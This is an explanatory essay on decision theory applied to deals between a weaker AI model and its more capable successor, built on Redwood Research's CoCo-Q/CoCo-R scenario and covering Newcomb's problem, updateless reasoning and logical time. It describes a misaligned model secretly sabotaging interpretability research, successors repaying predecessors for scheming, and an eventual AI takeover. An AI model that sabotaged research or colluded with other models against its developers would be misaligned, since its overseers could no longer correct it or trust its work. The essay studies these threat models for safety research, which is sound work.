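# Asymmetric prediction between a weaker AI model and its stronger successor

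## The deal, the two models and the reasoning that might bind the successor

Asymmetric prediction occurs when two agents interact and only one can work out what the other does. AI developers create such pairs whenever they replace a model with a more capable one. The successor can study its predecessor, read records of its behaviour and perhaps run a copy of it. The predecessor acts before the successor exists and has to guess how a more capable system will choose.

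The imbalance matters when the predecessor wants to make a deal that only the successor can carry out. By the time the successor decides, it already has what the deal offered it, and no court or contract compels it to give anything in return. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, offers one reason to think the successor would honour the deal anyway. The two models reason alike, and before either knew which one it would be, both would have approved a policy of keeping such deals. It is unclear whether this reasoning still applies once a model knows that it is the successor and what the predecessor did.

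### CoCo-Q, CoCo-R and two forms of deal

*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, opens with a story about two such models. In March 2028 an AI company uses a model named CoCo-Q to automate all its software engineering. CoCo-Q is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers did not intend, and it would take power if it could. It correctly predicts that an attempt would fail, because it is not capable enough and the company keeps it under control measures. It therefore mostly does what people ask, but occasionally sabotages research whose results are hard to check, without the company ever finding out. One example is interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning and goals from its internal workings. In December 2028 the company deploys CoCo-R, which is also misaligned and can do all AI research and development by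 itself. An AI takeover eventually follows.

Redwood Research thinks the company could have prevented this by paying CoCo-Q. The post uses "schemer" for a model that conspires against its developers. An early schemer has no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through a successor loyal to it, so it has few good alternatives to a deal. The company would give money to a foundation that looks after CoCo-Q's interests, with most of it held in escrow until people can establish, perhaps years later, whether CoCo-Q kept its side of the deal. In return, CoCo-Q would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it knows of. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, experts disagree about what a deal with an AI would look like, and the most basic version is a prompt that offers a reward for doing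 something verifiable.

CoCo-Q could also make a deal with its successor, CoCo-R. Including CoCo-R gives two forms of deal, which are easy to confuse.

In a *repayment*, CoCo-Q helps CoCo-R gain power, for instance by writing insecure software or holding back on safety research. Once in power, CoCo-R spends some of its resources on CoCo-Q's goals.

In an *inherited promise*, CoCo-Q promises its developers something that only a later model could deliver, and the developers give something in return now. For example, CoCo-Q might promise that CoCo-R will leave people in control of a share of future resources, although CoCo-R itself has promised nothing. Redwood Research's own proposal does not include an inherited promise, since CoCo-Q performs everything in it and CoCo-R is only the danger to avert.

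People have reason to want one form of the deal and not the other. If successors repay earlier models for scheming, those models have a reason to work for later ones against their developers. Developers could benefit, however, if successors keep promises they inherit, because they could then use a model they still control to obtain assurances about one they cannot. Much the same reasoning supports both forms, so anyone who hopes for these assurances also has to consider the risk that successors will repay scheming.

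### Why the predecessor might expect anything from its successor

Redwood Research lists three routes by which an early schemer could expect a successor to serve its goals: convergence, alignment and trading.

If the successor has similar goals by default, which is called convergence, it furthers the predecessor's goals by pursuing its own, and no deal is necessary. Redwood Research is sceptical that this will happen. If training selects a model's goals more or less at random from the many that are compatible with good performance, two models will seldom share the same goals, and developers could make a match rarer still by changing the training data between generations. Convergence is almost impossible if the models' preferences are self-regarding. In the discussion under *Making deals with early schemers*, one of the post's writers gave the example of an AI that cares about receiving certain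 inputs because they "feel good". A successor with the same kind of preference wants those inputs for itself and is indifferent to whether its predecessor gets any. A commenter objected that the predecessor's existence is at least some evidence that this sort of training produces these goals. The reply was that this supports accidental convergence but gives the predecessor no power to choose what its successor will want.

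The alignment route requires that power. The predecessor would use its part in the successor's training to shape the successor's goals. The company failed to do this with the predecessor, despite its advantages. The predecessor would have to do it in secret, with poorer feedback, and perhaps without having had much time to reflect on what it values.

The route that involves a deal is trading, in which a successor with different goals still rewards the predecessor because it believes that doing so is rational. Redwood Research guesses that this is less promising for the predecessor than trading with humans, because the two models "can't come to an agreement in advance". Humans already exist, so they can negotiate, put money in escrow and answer questions about the terms. A footnote compares the predecessor to someone in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the conquering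 army will show gratitude, a gamble with a mixed historical record. In another footnote, Redwood Research disagrees with the suggestion that a model good at colluding with its own copies would also be good at coordinating with future models. It thinks that copies can collude by picking the same arbitrary signal, whereas coordinating with a model that does not exist yet requires several difficult things unrelated to picking signals.

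The two models never meet, which is a serious obstacle to ordinary bargaining. It is less clearly an obstacle to the argument from decision theory, which holds that two agents may not need to meet if each can work out what they would have agreed to. That idea grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes.

### Newcomb's problem and two ways to choose

The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed Newcomb's problem in print in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the person and forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing, and the contents can no longer change.

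Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing the person does in the room affects the contents of the opaque box, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whatever it contains. An agent following CDT therefore takes both boxes, however good the predictor is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that is the best news, given what the act indicates about the world. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time. Someone who one-boxes can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and someone who two-boxes can expect $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $101,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that this recommendation holds whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Neal, a statistician, nevertheless argues that two-boxing is right when the predictor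 is only moderately accurate. Fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, as Neal observes, so any argument built on Newcomb's problem is open to the same dispute.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give a simple case that shows why the forecast should track the choice. Two identical deterministic programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability p to its partner's cooperating, computes an expected payoff of 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. But because the programs are identical, they must make the same choice, so they get either 2 each or 1 each. Their choices have a *logical dependence*, a link that comes from similar reasoning or from prediction and involves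 no physical influence.

Soares and Fallenstein add that the link need not be perfect. An AI faces the same kind of problem if its programmers can forecast with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. This matters for CoCo-Q and CoCo-R, which are not copies. They share a developer, probably a good deal of training data, and perhaps habits of reasoning. How much dependence this creates between their choices is an empirical question that the thought experiments don't settle.

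### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

In Newcomb's problem, the person in the room cannot see into the opaque box, whereas the successor knows whether the predecessor helped. The version in which both boxes are transparent is a closer comparison. Neal notes that advocates of CDT and of EDT widely agree on taking both boxes in that case. EDT recommends this because the chooser can already see the million dollars and would learn nothing more about it by leaving the thousand behind. A predictor who foresees this reasoning leaves the big box empty.

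Some philosophers find nothing wrong with that outcome. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a close relative of the theory described below, holds that taking both transparent boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. It also grants that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million dollars. On this view, the predictor is paying people to be irrational, so the fact that rational people end up with less money does not count against them.

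By contrast, an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), chooses a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what it does for every observation it might make. It chooses the policy that looks best from a starting state of knowledge and then follows it, whatever it learns later. Soares and Fallenstein call this comparison of whole policies instead of single acts "policy selection".

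Counterfactual mugging, one of Dai's examples, shows what an agent gives up by taking this step. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it forecast that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying now loses $100 for certain, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. But before the toss, if the predictor makes no mistakes, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry, describes CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent in this problem because agents using them would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss, but refuse once the coin lands heads. The entry connects this to AI, since an advanced system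 has to analyse its own behaviour and that of the next generation it may build.

A CDT agent can solve part of the problem by committing itself early. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that knows it is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself before it is copied so that it cooperates. This reasoning applies only to forecasts that other agents have not yet made. If someone has already copied the agent's original code and forecasts from that copy, the agent treats the copy's behaviour as independent of its own current actions and sees no gain in rewriting itself.

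The successor is in this late position from the start. Its predecessor made a forecast and acted on it before the successor could choose anything, so the successor never had an earlier chance to bind itself. Within decision theory, only a theory that evaluates policies from a state of knowledge the successor may never have had could bind it to the deal. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests a friendlier way to think about these theories, as something like "cooperating with your past self". This makes the advice easier for an ordinary agent to accept, but it fits a successor only loosely, because a different model, possibly with different goals, took the risk.

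UDT also has to handle logical uncertainty. Unlike uncertainty about a coin toss, this is uncertainty about facts that computation would settle, such as the output of a program or a distant digit of pi. Even if CoCo-Q had a complete description of CoCo-R, it might lack the computing power to derive from it what CoCo-R would do in a given situation. Dai called the treatment of logical uncertainty an open problem and put a placeholder in the theory, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow supplies the probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, this subroutine has to examine the predictor and estimate how closely the predictor's forecast follows the agent's choice. Five years later, Soares and Fallenstein still knew of no fully satisfactory account of what would follow if an algorithm produced a different output from the one it does produce.

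### The argument for honouring, step by step

For a repayment, the updateless argument goes like this.

1. A model considers deals between earlier and later models in general, without knowing which of the two it is.
2. It compares two policies for the later model. If later models honour, earlier models that foresee this will help them. If later models renege, earlier models that foresee this will keep their help to themselves.
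3. Both models reason alike, so the policy that this reasoning selects is the policy of both. Neither can select honouring for its partner and reneging for itself.
4. Where the help is worth more to the later model than honouring costs it, and the repayment is worth more to the earlier model than the help costs it, honouring is better for a model that might turn out to be either.
5. The successor then learns that it is the successor and that the help has arrived. It does not reopen the comparison. It honours.

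An inherited promise adds the developers as a party. They give something because the predecessor has promised, so they too must find the forecast believable. The successor's stake is also less direct, because it gains only if some of what the developers gave reaches it, for example as wider freedom to act. A blunter objection, that a misaligned AI would not keep a promise once it had power, applies to both forms.

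The argument depends heavily on the state of knowledge in step 1, which both models must share and which must leave open which of the two a model is. The successor was never in such a state, because it was the later model from the first day of its training. The argument requires it to reason as if it had information about deals between models, but not about which model it is or what the predecessor has already done. Many states of knowledge fit that description, and they lead to different conclusions. The predecessor's interests count as much as the successor's if the chance of being the earlier model is set at 1 in 2, but hardly count if it is set at 1 in 100. If the two models have different goals, a model that is uncertain which one it is must also be uncertain what its goals are. It would have to average the two sets of goals in some way, and it is hard to see why a successor that is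 certain of its own goals should be bound by that average.

The successor's computing power makes this worse. UDT keeps an agent from revising its policy based on what it observes, but a sufficiently capable successor might conclude that CoCo-Q helped without observing anything, by starting from the supposedly ignorant position and reasoning about what a model like CoCo-Q would do. To stay ignorant, it would have to set aside the results of some of its own calculations as well as its observations, and there is no settled account of which ones. The informal idea of logical time, which orders computations by which ones take others into account, is one attempt to make sense of the problem.

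### A parallel among states

Human institutions face a version of this difficulty, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example. In it, an AI-driven surge in technology will let either the United States or China dominate. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each country values resources logarithmically, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000.

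At even odds, each power would accept a guaranteed 100 units in place of the gamble. Together they need only 200 of the 10,000 units to be as well off as they are without a deal, so the surplus from a deal is 9,800 units, or 98% of the total. The surplus shrinks as the odds tilt, to 60.2% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, 36.9% at 95% and 8.8% at 99%. Both powers prefer an even split to the gamble only while each has at least about an 8% chance of winning. Forethought also proves that, whatever the current odds, the two sides should expect the surplus to shrink from one day to the next, so on average they lose by waiting.

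This has the same structure as step 4. Both parties find the agreement attractive while neither knows which will be strong, but the strong one finds it unattractive afterwards. Forethought compares this to the veil of ignorance, which John Harsanyi and John Rawls used to ask what rules people would choose for a society without knowing their own place in it, and adds that the powers would be behind only a partial veil.

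The powers are better placed than the two models, however, because they go through a period of shared uncertainty during which they can talk. Even so, Forethought does not expect the memory of that period to hold the deal together. It thinks a side that becomes confident it could take most of the resources by defecting has a strong self-interested reason to do so. The paper therefore turns to ways of enforcing the deal. The two sides could grow in step so that neither can break away, build AI systems that carry out the terms even against their owner's wishes, or jointly build an enforcer. A predecessor has none of these options. Its successor starts at the far end of Forethought's scale, where the odds are no longer in doubt and the surplus is gone. Updateless reasoning would have to hold the successor to the deal without any outside enforcement.

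### How good the forecast has to be

In a narrower version of the argument, the successor considers only which policy would have best served its own goals, judged from before it knew whether the predecessor would help. It doesn't have to imagine being the predecessor. The successor then has a purely selfish reason to honour the deal, because a policy of honouring it attracts help. This version avoids the puzzles about shared goals and shared positions, but it depends heavily on how well the predecessor can predict the successor's behaviour.

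This illustration uses invented numbers. The successor gains B from the predecessor's help and loses c, which is less than B, by honouring the deal. The predecessor helps only if it forecasts that the successor will honour the deal, and its forecast is right with probability a, whatever the successor's policy.

A successor with the policy of honouring receives help with probability a and then pays for it, so the policy is worth a(B − c). A successor with the policy of reneging receives help only when the predecessor misjudges it, with probability 1 − a, and pays nothing, so the policy is worth (1 − a)B. Honouring is the better policy when a(B − c) > (1 − a)B, which rearranges to

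a > B / (2B − c).

With B set at 10, the results are these:

| Cost of honouring (c) | Accuracy needed | Honour / renege at a = 0.6 | Honour / renege at a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 5.4 / 4.0 | 8.1 / 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 4.5 / 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.2 / 4.0 | 1.8 / 1.0 |

The threshold behaves much as it does in Newcomb's problem. When the temptation c is small compared with the stake B, a forecaster only needs to be slightly better than chance, but it must be nearly perfect as c approaches B. A predecessor with poor forecasts would therefore do better to seek a small share of the successor's gain. A crude guess about CoCo-R's character may be enough if CoCo-Q seeks a thousandth of what CoCo-R gains, but CoCo-Q must be right at least two-thirds of the time if it seeks half.

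The predecessor's forecast has to vary with what the particular successor would do, and a good overall record doesn't guarantee that. If most successors renege, a predecessor that expects all of them to renege and never helps any is nearly always right, but no successor could have gained anything by being the kind that honours the deal. The same is true if the predecessor trusts and helps every successor. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the corresponding general condition for EDT to one-box. The probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing must be higher for people who two-box than for people who one-box, by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. With the usual prizes, that ratio is 0.001.

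In practice, an agent that selects policies can be sensitive to how accurate its predictor is. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a learning agent faced Newcomb's problem with predictors of varying accuracy, down to one that guessed at random, and consistently picked the policy with the highest reward. That agent had full information about the rewards, whereas the successor would have to estimate how accurate its predecessor's forecast had been.

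These calculations apply only before the help arrives. Afterwards, the successor has B if it reneges and B − c if it honours the deal, so reneging is better by exactly c, whatever the value of a. A successor that follows CDT reneges because honouring the deal would only cause it to lose c. One that follows EDT reneges because it already knows it was helped, so honouring the deal gives no further evidence about that. One that follows UDT honours the deal if, judged from its starting state, the forecast depended closely enough on its policy.

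The successor is well placed to check whether the predecessor's forecast depended on the successor's policy. It can work out what the predecessor did, from the records or by running the predecessor again, and it can examine how the predecessor arrived at its forecast. It may find careful reasoning about systems like itself, or a hopeful guess that would have been the same whatever the successor was like. If it was such a guess, the successor's policy had no influence on the predecessor's decision to help, and even UDT gives the successor no reason to keep its side of the deal. The predecessor cannot inspect the successor in this way, even though the accuracy a has to come from the predecessor's forecast.

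## Parfit's hitchhiker and the idea of logical time

A predecessor that cannot run its successor has to judge it by other means. The driver in the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem faces a similar problem. A traveller is dying in the desert, and the driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller promises to pay on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise once they arrive, so must decide in the desert whether to believe it. Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) casts the driver as Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his research on facial expressions, who reads the traveller's face to decide whether to trust them.

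CoCo-R is in the traveller's position, and CoCo-Q, which has to help first, is in the driver's.

### Why the traveller might pay

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume that the lift costs $1,000, that being left in the desert is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, travellers who follow CDT or EDT would refuse to pay, for the same reasons they take both transparent boxes. They can foresee this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind.

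Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time about either kind of traveller. Counting death as $0, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The driver asks for only a thousandth of what the lift is worth, so by the formula in the previous section, paying would be the better policy even if the driver were only 50.03% accurate.

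Yudkowsky and Soares recommend paying. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, including whatever other people do because they predicted that output. They point out that paying the driver is equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because of how the two stories are told. Whether the traveller should pay is therefore as disputed as whether to take both transparent boxes, which Wolfgang Schwarz defends doing in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

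The hitchhiker case shows that a forecast can link two people's choices even if the people are nothing alike. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) separates two sources of correlation. In the first, twins choose alike because they use similar decision functions. In the second, the traveller's decision function is an input to the driver's, though the two may reason quite differently. The argument for honouring the deal relied on the two models reasoning alike. If CoCo-Q can forecast CoCo-R well enough, the deal might survive even if they reason differently.

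### Earlier and later in logical time

Demski explains logical time with a game of chess. A player considers moving a bishop, plays out the rest of the game mentally, loses that imagined game within a few moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game depends on the outcome of the imagined one, so in Demski's terms it is logically later.

Demski describes logical time as an "intuition pump", asks readers not to take it too seriously, and does not want anyone to define it formally. Any precise version would have to be a theory of logical causality, which would explain what would change if a computation had a different result. Talking about time would add nothing to that theory. A commenter suggested the name "functional time" instead, but Demski preferred "logical" because it brings out the paradox that logical truths are timeless, yet any system for proving them has to prove some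 before others.

To predict an event, an agent has to take it into account, so the agent is trying to place itself later than the event in logical time. When two agents try to predict each other, each tries to be the later one, but being later can be a disadvantage. In the game of chicken, two motorists drive towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A motorist who has foreseen that the other will go straight can only swerve, so it is better to be the one whose choice is settled first. CoCo-R has a similar interest in being early, because it gains from the deal only if CoCo-Q can take CoCo-R's policy into account.

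In logical time, Ekman, the face reader, appears to come after the traveller's choice, even though the traveller has not made it yet. He can predict the choice without reproducing the traveller's thoughts because he has seen many faces and learned how the people behind them behaved, and the traveller's mind works much like theirs. Demski attributes Ekman's success to a logical fact that comes much earlier in logical time than either Ekman or the traveller and governs the connection between expressions and behaviour. CoCo-Q has no face to read, so it would need some comparable regularity, such as how models trained by the same company treat commitments, and it would have to find evidence for it in models weaker than CoCo-R.

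This way of forecasting also explains the title of Demski's post. An agent facing a decision looks at similar problems small enough for it to work through, including the same game played by agents that have had less time to think. These small cases are like earlier rounds of a repeated game, so the agent can use strategies that normally require repetition, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates with those who cooperated before. This gives CoCo-R a possible reason to honour a deal it will face only once. The reason is weak, though, because the folk theorem shows that repeated play can sustain almost any outcome, including a history in which predecessors help and successors repay, or one in which nobody does either.

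### Ordering by proofs, by logics and by computing time

In Demski's simplest toy model, a theorem prover works through every theorem in a fixed order, such as shortest proofs first. A fact's place in logical time is when the prover reaches it. If an agent bases its decision on facts with short proofs, but the proof of what it decides is long, the decision comes later than the facts.

Logical time gains a second dimension when the predictor reasons in a stronger logic than the agent, one with more axioms. Extra axioms can make proofs much shorter, so the predictor may quickly prove what the agent will do, while the agent can search through much longer proofs. The agent is then later in proof length, and the predictor is later in logical strength. In the agent's weaker logic, the prediction has a short proof and is therefore early and beyond the agent's influence. Yet an outside observer can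 see that agents do better if they act as though they control the prediction. A formal version of Newcomb's problem with a weak predictor makes this puzzle exact. A stronger logic also carries a risk, because if the added axioms contradict the rest, the predictor can prove false statements.

Logical inductors bring the two dimensions together. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats an algorithm's probabilities as market prices. A share in a logical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. That price is sensible for the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, if there is no fast way to find the digit. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements each day. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in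 reasonable (polynomial) time can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists for any theorem prover of this kind.

This condition forces the inductor to learn patterns before it can prove the individual cases. Suppose a list of true statements φ₁, φ₂, … is easy to generate but slow to prove. The price of φₙ on day n must approach $1 as n grows, even if the prover does not reach φₙ until long afterwards. If the price stayed too low, a trader could buy a share each day, wait for the proofs and collect an endless profit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he could reasonably trust new ones he could not check.

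Given enough computing time, an inductor also learns to predict what stronger logics would prove. Demski concludes that computing time and logical strength become more or less the same thing, which leaves a single scale from weak to powerful.

### What a weak forecaster can know about a strong agent

Demski's most important result for the deal is that a weak inductor can often predict a powerful one, though this single scale might suggest otherwise. If a powerful agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern of decisions in some situation, some inductors that have run for much less time have learned enough to forecast those decisions accurately. They do this as Hardy did, by extending a pattern from cases they can check.

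The young inductor's predictions will have some chance of error because it cannot run the powerful agent's computation, which is the only way to be certain. In Demski's account, the later agent always adds a small amount of information, even when its action is highly predictable. CoCo-Q can tolerate such errors if it asks for only a small share of what its help is worth.

There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to CoCo-Q. First, Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, so they don't imply any particular accuracy for a single forecast in March 2028. Second, the inductor learns from cases that the prover eventually settles, but CoCo-Q may have no settled case in which a successor had real power and chose whether to keep a deal. Smaller experiments might substitute for one, but models' behavior could change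 once they are powerful enough to get away with reneging.

Results about equally powerful agents don't help much either. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* proves that inductors of similar strength, playing a game repeatedly, settle into a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play from which no player gains by departing. The result can fail when one inductor is much stronger than the other. In one example, a weak inductor is rewarded when its coin differs from a stronger opponent's, and the opponent is rewarded when the coins match. The weak inductor also gets a small payoff if both coins show heads. Two equally strong inductors would each play heads about half the time. But the stronger inductor can simulate which move its opponent will rate best, so the weak one almost never manages to differ, and it plays heads to get the small payoff.

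### Whether the successor is upstream of the deal

The successor comes before the deal in logical time if the deal was made because of what the successor would do. The idea of logical time can be used to argue either that CoCo-R is in that position or that it isn't.

If logical order follows the order of computation, CoCo-Q comes first. CoCo-R can run CoCo-Q's reasoning or read the records, learn that CoCo-Q helped, and then decide what to do. CoCo-R is to CoCo-Q as the chess player is to the imagined game. It treats the help as a fixed fact, so it loses nothing by reneging.

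If CoCo-Q acted on a forecast of CoCo-R's policy, that policy comes first in logical time. CoCo-Q would not have helped if it had forecast a different policy, so CoCo-R has reason to treat the help as depending on its own policy.

Both answers can be correct because they are about different things. One is about CoCo-R's policy, which covers what it would do if it received help, and the other is about its act after receiving the help. In logical order, the policy comes first, then CoCo-Q's forecast of it, then the help, and finally the act. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with calculators helps explain how the policy can come first when nobody has built CoCo-R yet. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, no matter which one someone switches on first. CoCo-Q is like a calculator that sometimes gets a digit wrong, so the connection between its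 forecast and the policy is weaker but still exists.

Each model therefore responds to something about the other, creating a loop. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes four ways in which two decisions can be related: neither uses information about the other, only the first does, only the second does, or each tries to. The last arrangement can fail. If each agent fully simulates the other before deciding, neither ever finishes. If an agent always does the opposite of what it sees predicted, no prediction it sees can be accurate. The two models avoid endless simulation because only CoCo-R can simulate its partner, and the CoCo-Q it simulates contains only a rough forecast of CoCo-R. The loop can still have more than one consistent outcome. CoCo-Q might expect CoCo-R to honour the deal, help and be repaid, or it might correctly expect CoCo-R to renege and offer nothing.

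### What would make the successor put its policy first

Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary medical case to distinguish a predictor from a mere correlation. An arterial lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be pointless, because people's reasoning about whether to smoke doesn't affect whether they have the lesion. CoCo-Q's forecast might resemble the lesion if it rested on a feature that merely tends to accompany honouring deals, such as the mix of training data. It would resemble Newcomb's predictor if CoCo-Q worked through how CoCo-R would reason about deals. Face reading is somewhere in between, as is, probably, any forecast CoCo-Q could make.

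In the in-between cases, CoCo-R might accept that CoCo-Q relied on a general pattern among successors, yet be tempted to renege because its own decision adds only the small amount of information that no weaker model could have foreseen. It would then expect the pattern to survive. But other successors can reason in the same way, and if they all do, there is no reliable pattern of honouring for a competent predecessor to forecast. CoCo-R has to decide whether it is choosing only for itself or determining what this kind of reasoning concludes in general. Under CDT, it is choosing only for itself, whatever the evidence about the forecast, so better evidence would only sway a successor that already takes predictions into account.

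A weaker model must also be able to work out CoCo-R's policy. Demski's earlier post *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) has a strong agent choose its policy at an early stage of its reasoning and use its full power only to carry the policy out. If the early stage is the logarithm of the late one, an inductor on day 1,000,000 chooses its policy using its beliefs from about day 14. A much weaker predictor can reproduce those early beliefs and respond to the policy. A comment under *Predictable Exploration*, which sets out a similar two-stage method, reads: "You place yourself upstream of more things if you think less before deciding." Commenting on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), jessicata likewise wrote that an agent that sets aside what it learns by computation will commit early in logical time when this benefits it, so that even predictors with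 little computing power know its policy.

Deciding early is risky because an inductor's beliefs on day 14 may be nonsense, and Demski's method doesn't specify how early is too early. In a comment on the 2017 post, Martín Soto argued that no general solution exists. To avoid choosing too early, with too little information, or too late, with too much, an agent would already have to know which information it wants to use.

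CoCo-R may not have an early enough stage to return to. Demski considers an agent whose creator inspects its code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Choosing a policy early solves this problem only if the agent cannot yet infer from its starting information that it exists. CoCo-R's training data could similarly contain the records of CoCo-Q's help. Its earliest coherent beliefs might then already include the fact that it was helped, in which case it would have to ignore that fact deliberately.

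### Whether the two models would order events alike

A commenter named dranorter, writing under Demski's 2018 post, recalled the example that originally motivated the term "logical time". Ekman has just caught the traveller lying, and the traveller wants a second chance. Repeating the promise is useless, even if Ekman detects no lie this time, because the person making it is the same one who had to lie a moment ago. The traveller has to show that they have since thought through what happens to travellers who refuse to pay, and are now in the logical future of those events. They must also show that they won't think their way to a different answer during the drive. For CoCo-R, the drive corresponds to the very long period between CoCo-Q's decision and its own, during which it gains a new round of training and far more capacity to reconsider. Redwood Research allows that the reward might come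 from some later successor, which would make that period longer still.

If Ekman and the traveller shared one idea of logical time, and knew it, dranorter thinks the proof might be easy. It would be like proving that you remember a real event by mentioning a trivial detail or giving an agreed signal. But the events are imaginary, and two agents may imagine different histories of the same game. Dranorter asked when, and how far, agents have an incentive to use compatible notions of logical time.

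The incentives of CoCo-Q and CoCo-R align only until the help arrives. Before then, both would gain from an ordering in which CoCo-R's policy comes first, because only that ordering makes the trade possible. Afterwards, CoCo-R avoids repaying by switching to the ordering in which the help comes first. A successor has a reason not to switch only if it judges its choice of ordering from before the help arrived, and whether it should do so is the question in dispute.

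Even a successor willing to do so might pick a different starting point from the one its predecessor had in mind. If CoCo-R settles its policy at a stage of reasoning that CoCo-Q cannot reach, CoCo-Q cannot work out the policy. The two models cannot talk beforehand to agree on a stage, and updateless reasoning may not supply one. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* argues that UDT lacks the concepts needed for coordination between several agents, and suggests that this is connected to its difficulties with logical uncertainty.

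## Newcomb's problem with a predictor weaker than the agent

In April 2010 Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can outthink the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev later posted it online under the username cousin_it. The topic page *Agent Simulates Predictor* on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the debate, lists Slepnev's post with seven others on the same puzzle.

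The predictor cannot run the agent's reasoning in full, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has. The agent, however, can simulate the predictor and learn what it predicted. The agent then treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. To foresee this, the predictor only needs to know that the agent will work out the prediction and then prefer both boxes, whatever the prediction was. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to simulate the predictor could have taken one box and received $1 million.

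CoCo-R is the agent and CoCo-Q is the predictor. Filling the box corresponds to helping, taking one box to honouring the deal, and taking both to reneging. CoCo-Q withholds its help because it can tell, without a detailed forecast, that such a powerful model will renege once it knows it was helped. The analogy is imperfect because the agent in Newcomb's problem still has a choice to make when the box is empty, while CoCo-R has no deal to honour if CoCo-Q never helped.

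A UDT agent fails here too, although it would leave the $1,000 behind if both boxes were transparent. It learns what the box contains by calculating rather than by looking, and UDT as Wei Dai first formulated it has no rule for ignoring the results of a calculation or for deciding to stop thinking.

A stronger predictor would give even a CDT agent a reason to take one box. Neal considers a predictor that closely simulates the participant's thoughts. Someone deliberating might then be the simulated participant, whose decision to take one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real participant's box. Neal thinks the obstacles to simulating a human this well almost certainly can't be overcome, and that the right choice for an AI may differ from the right choice for a human. The argument doesn't apply to CoCo-R, because CoCo-Q is too weak to run a copy of CoCo-R, which can therefore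 rule out being a simulation in CoCo-Q's forecast.

### More computing power or stronger axioms

To make the problem exact, researchers modeled thinking as a search for proofs. They used two sets of axioms: Peano arithmetic (PA), which describes the whole numbers, and ZFC, a stronger system that describes sets. ZFC can prove that everything PA proves is true, which PA cannot prove about itself.

The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000 (both prizes), then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing. It takes the action in the first proof it finds, or takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take only that box.

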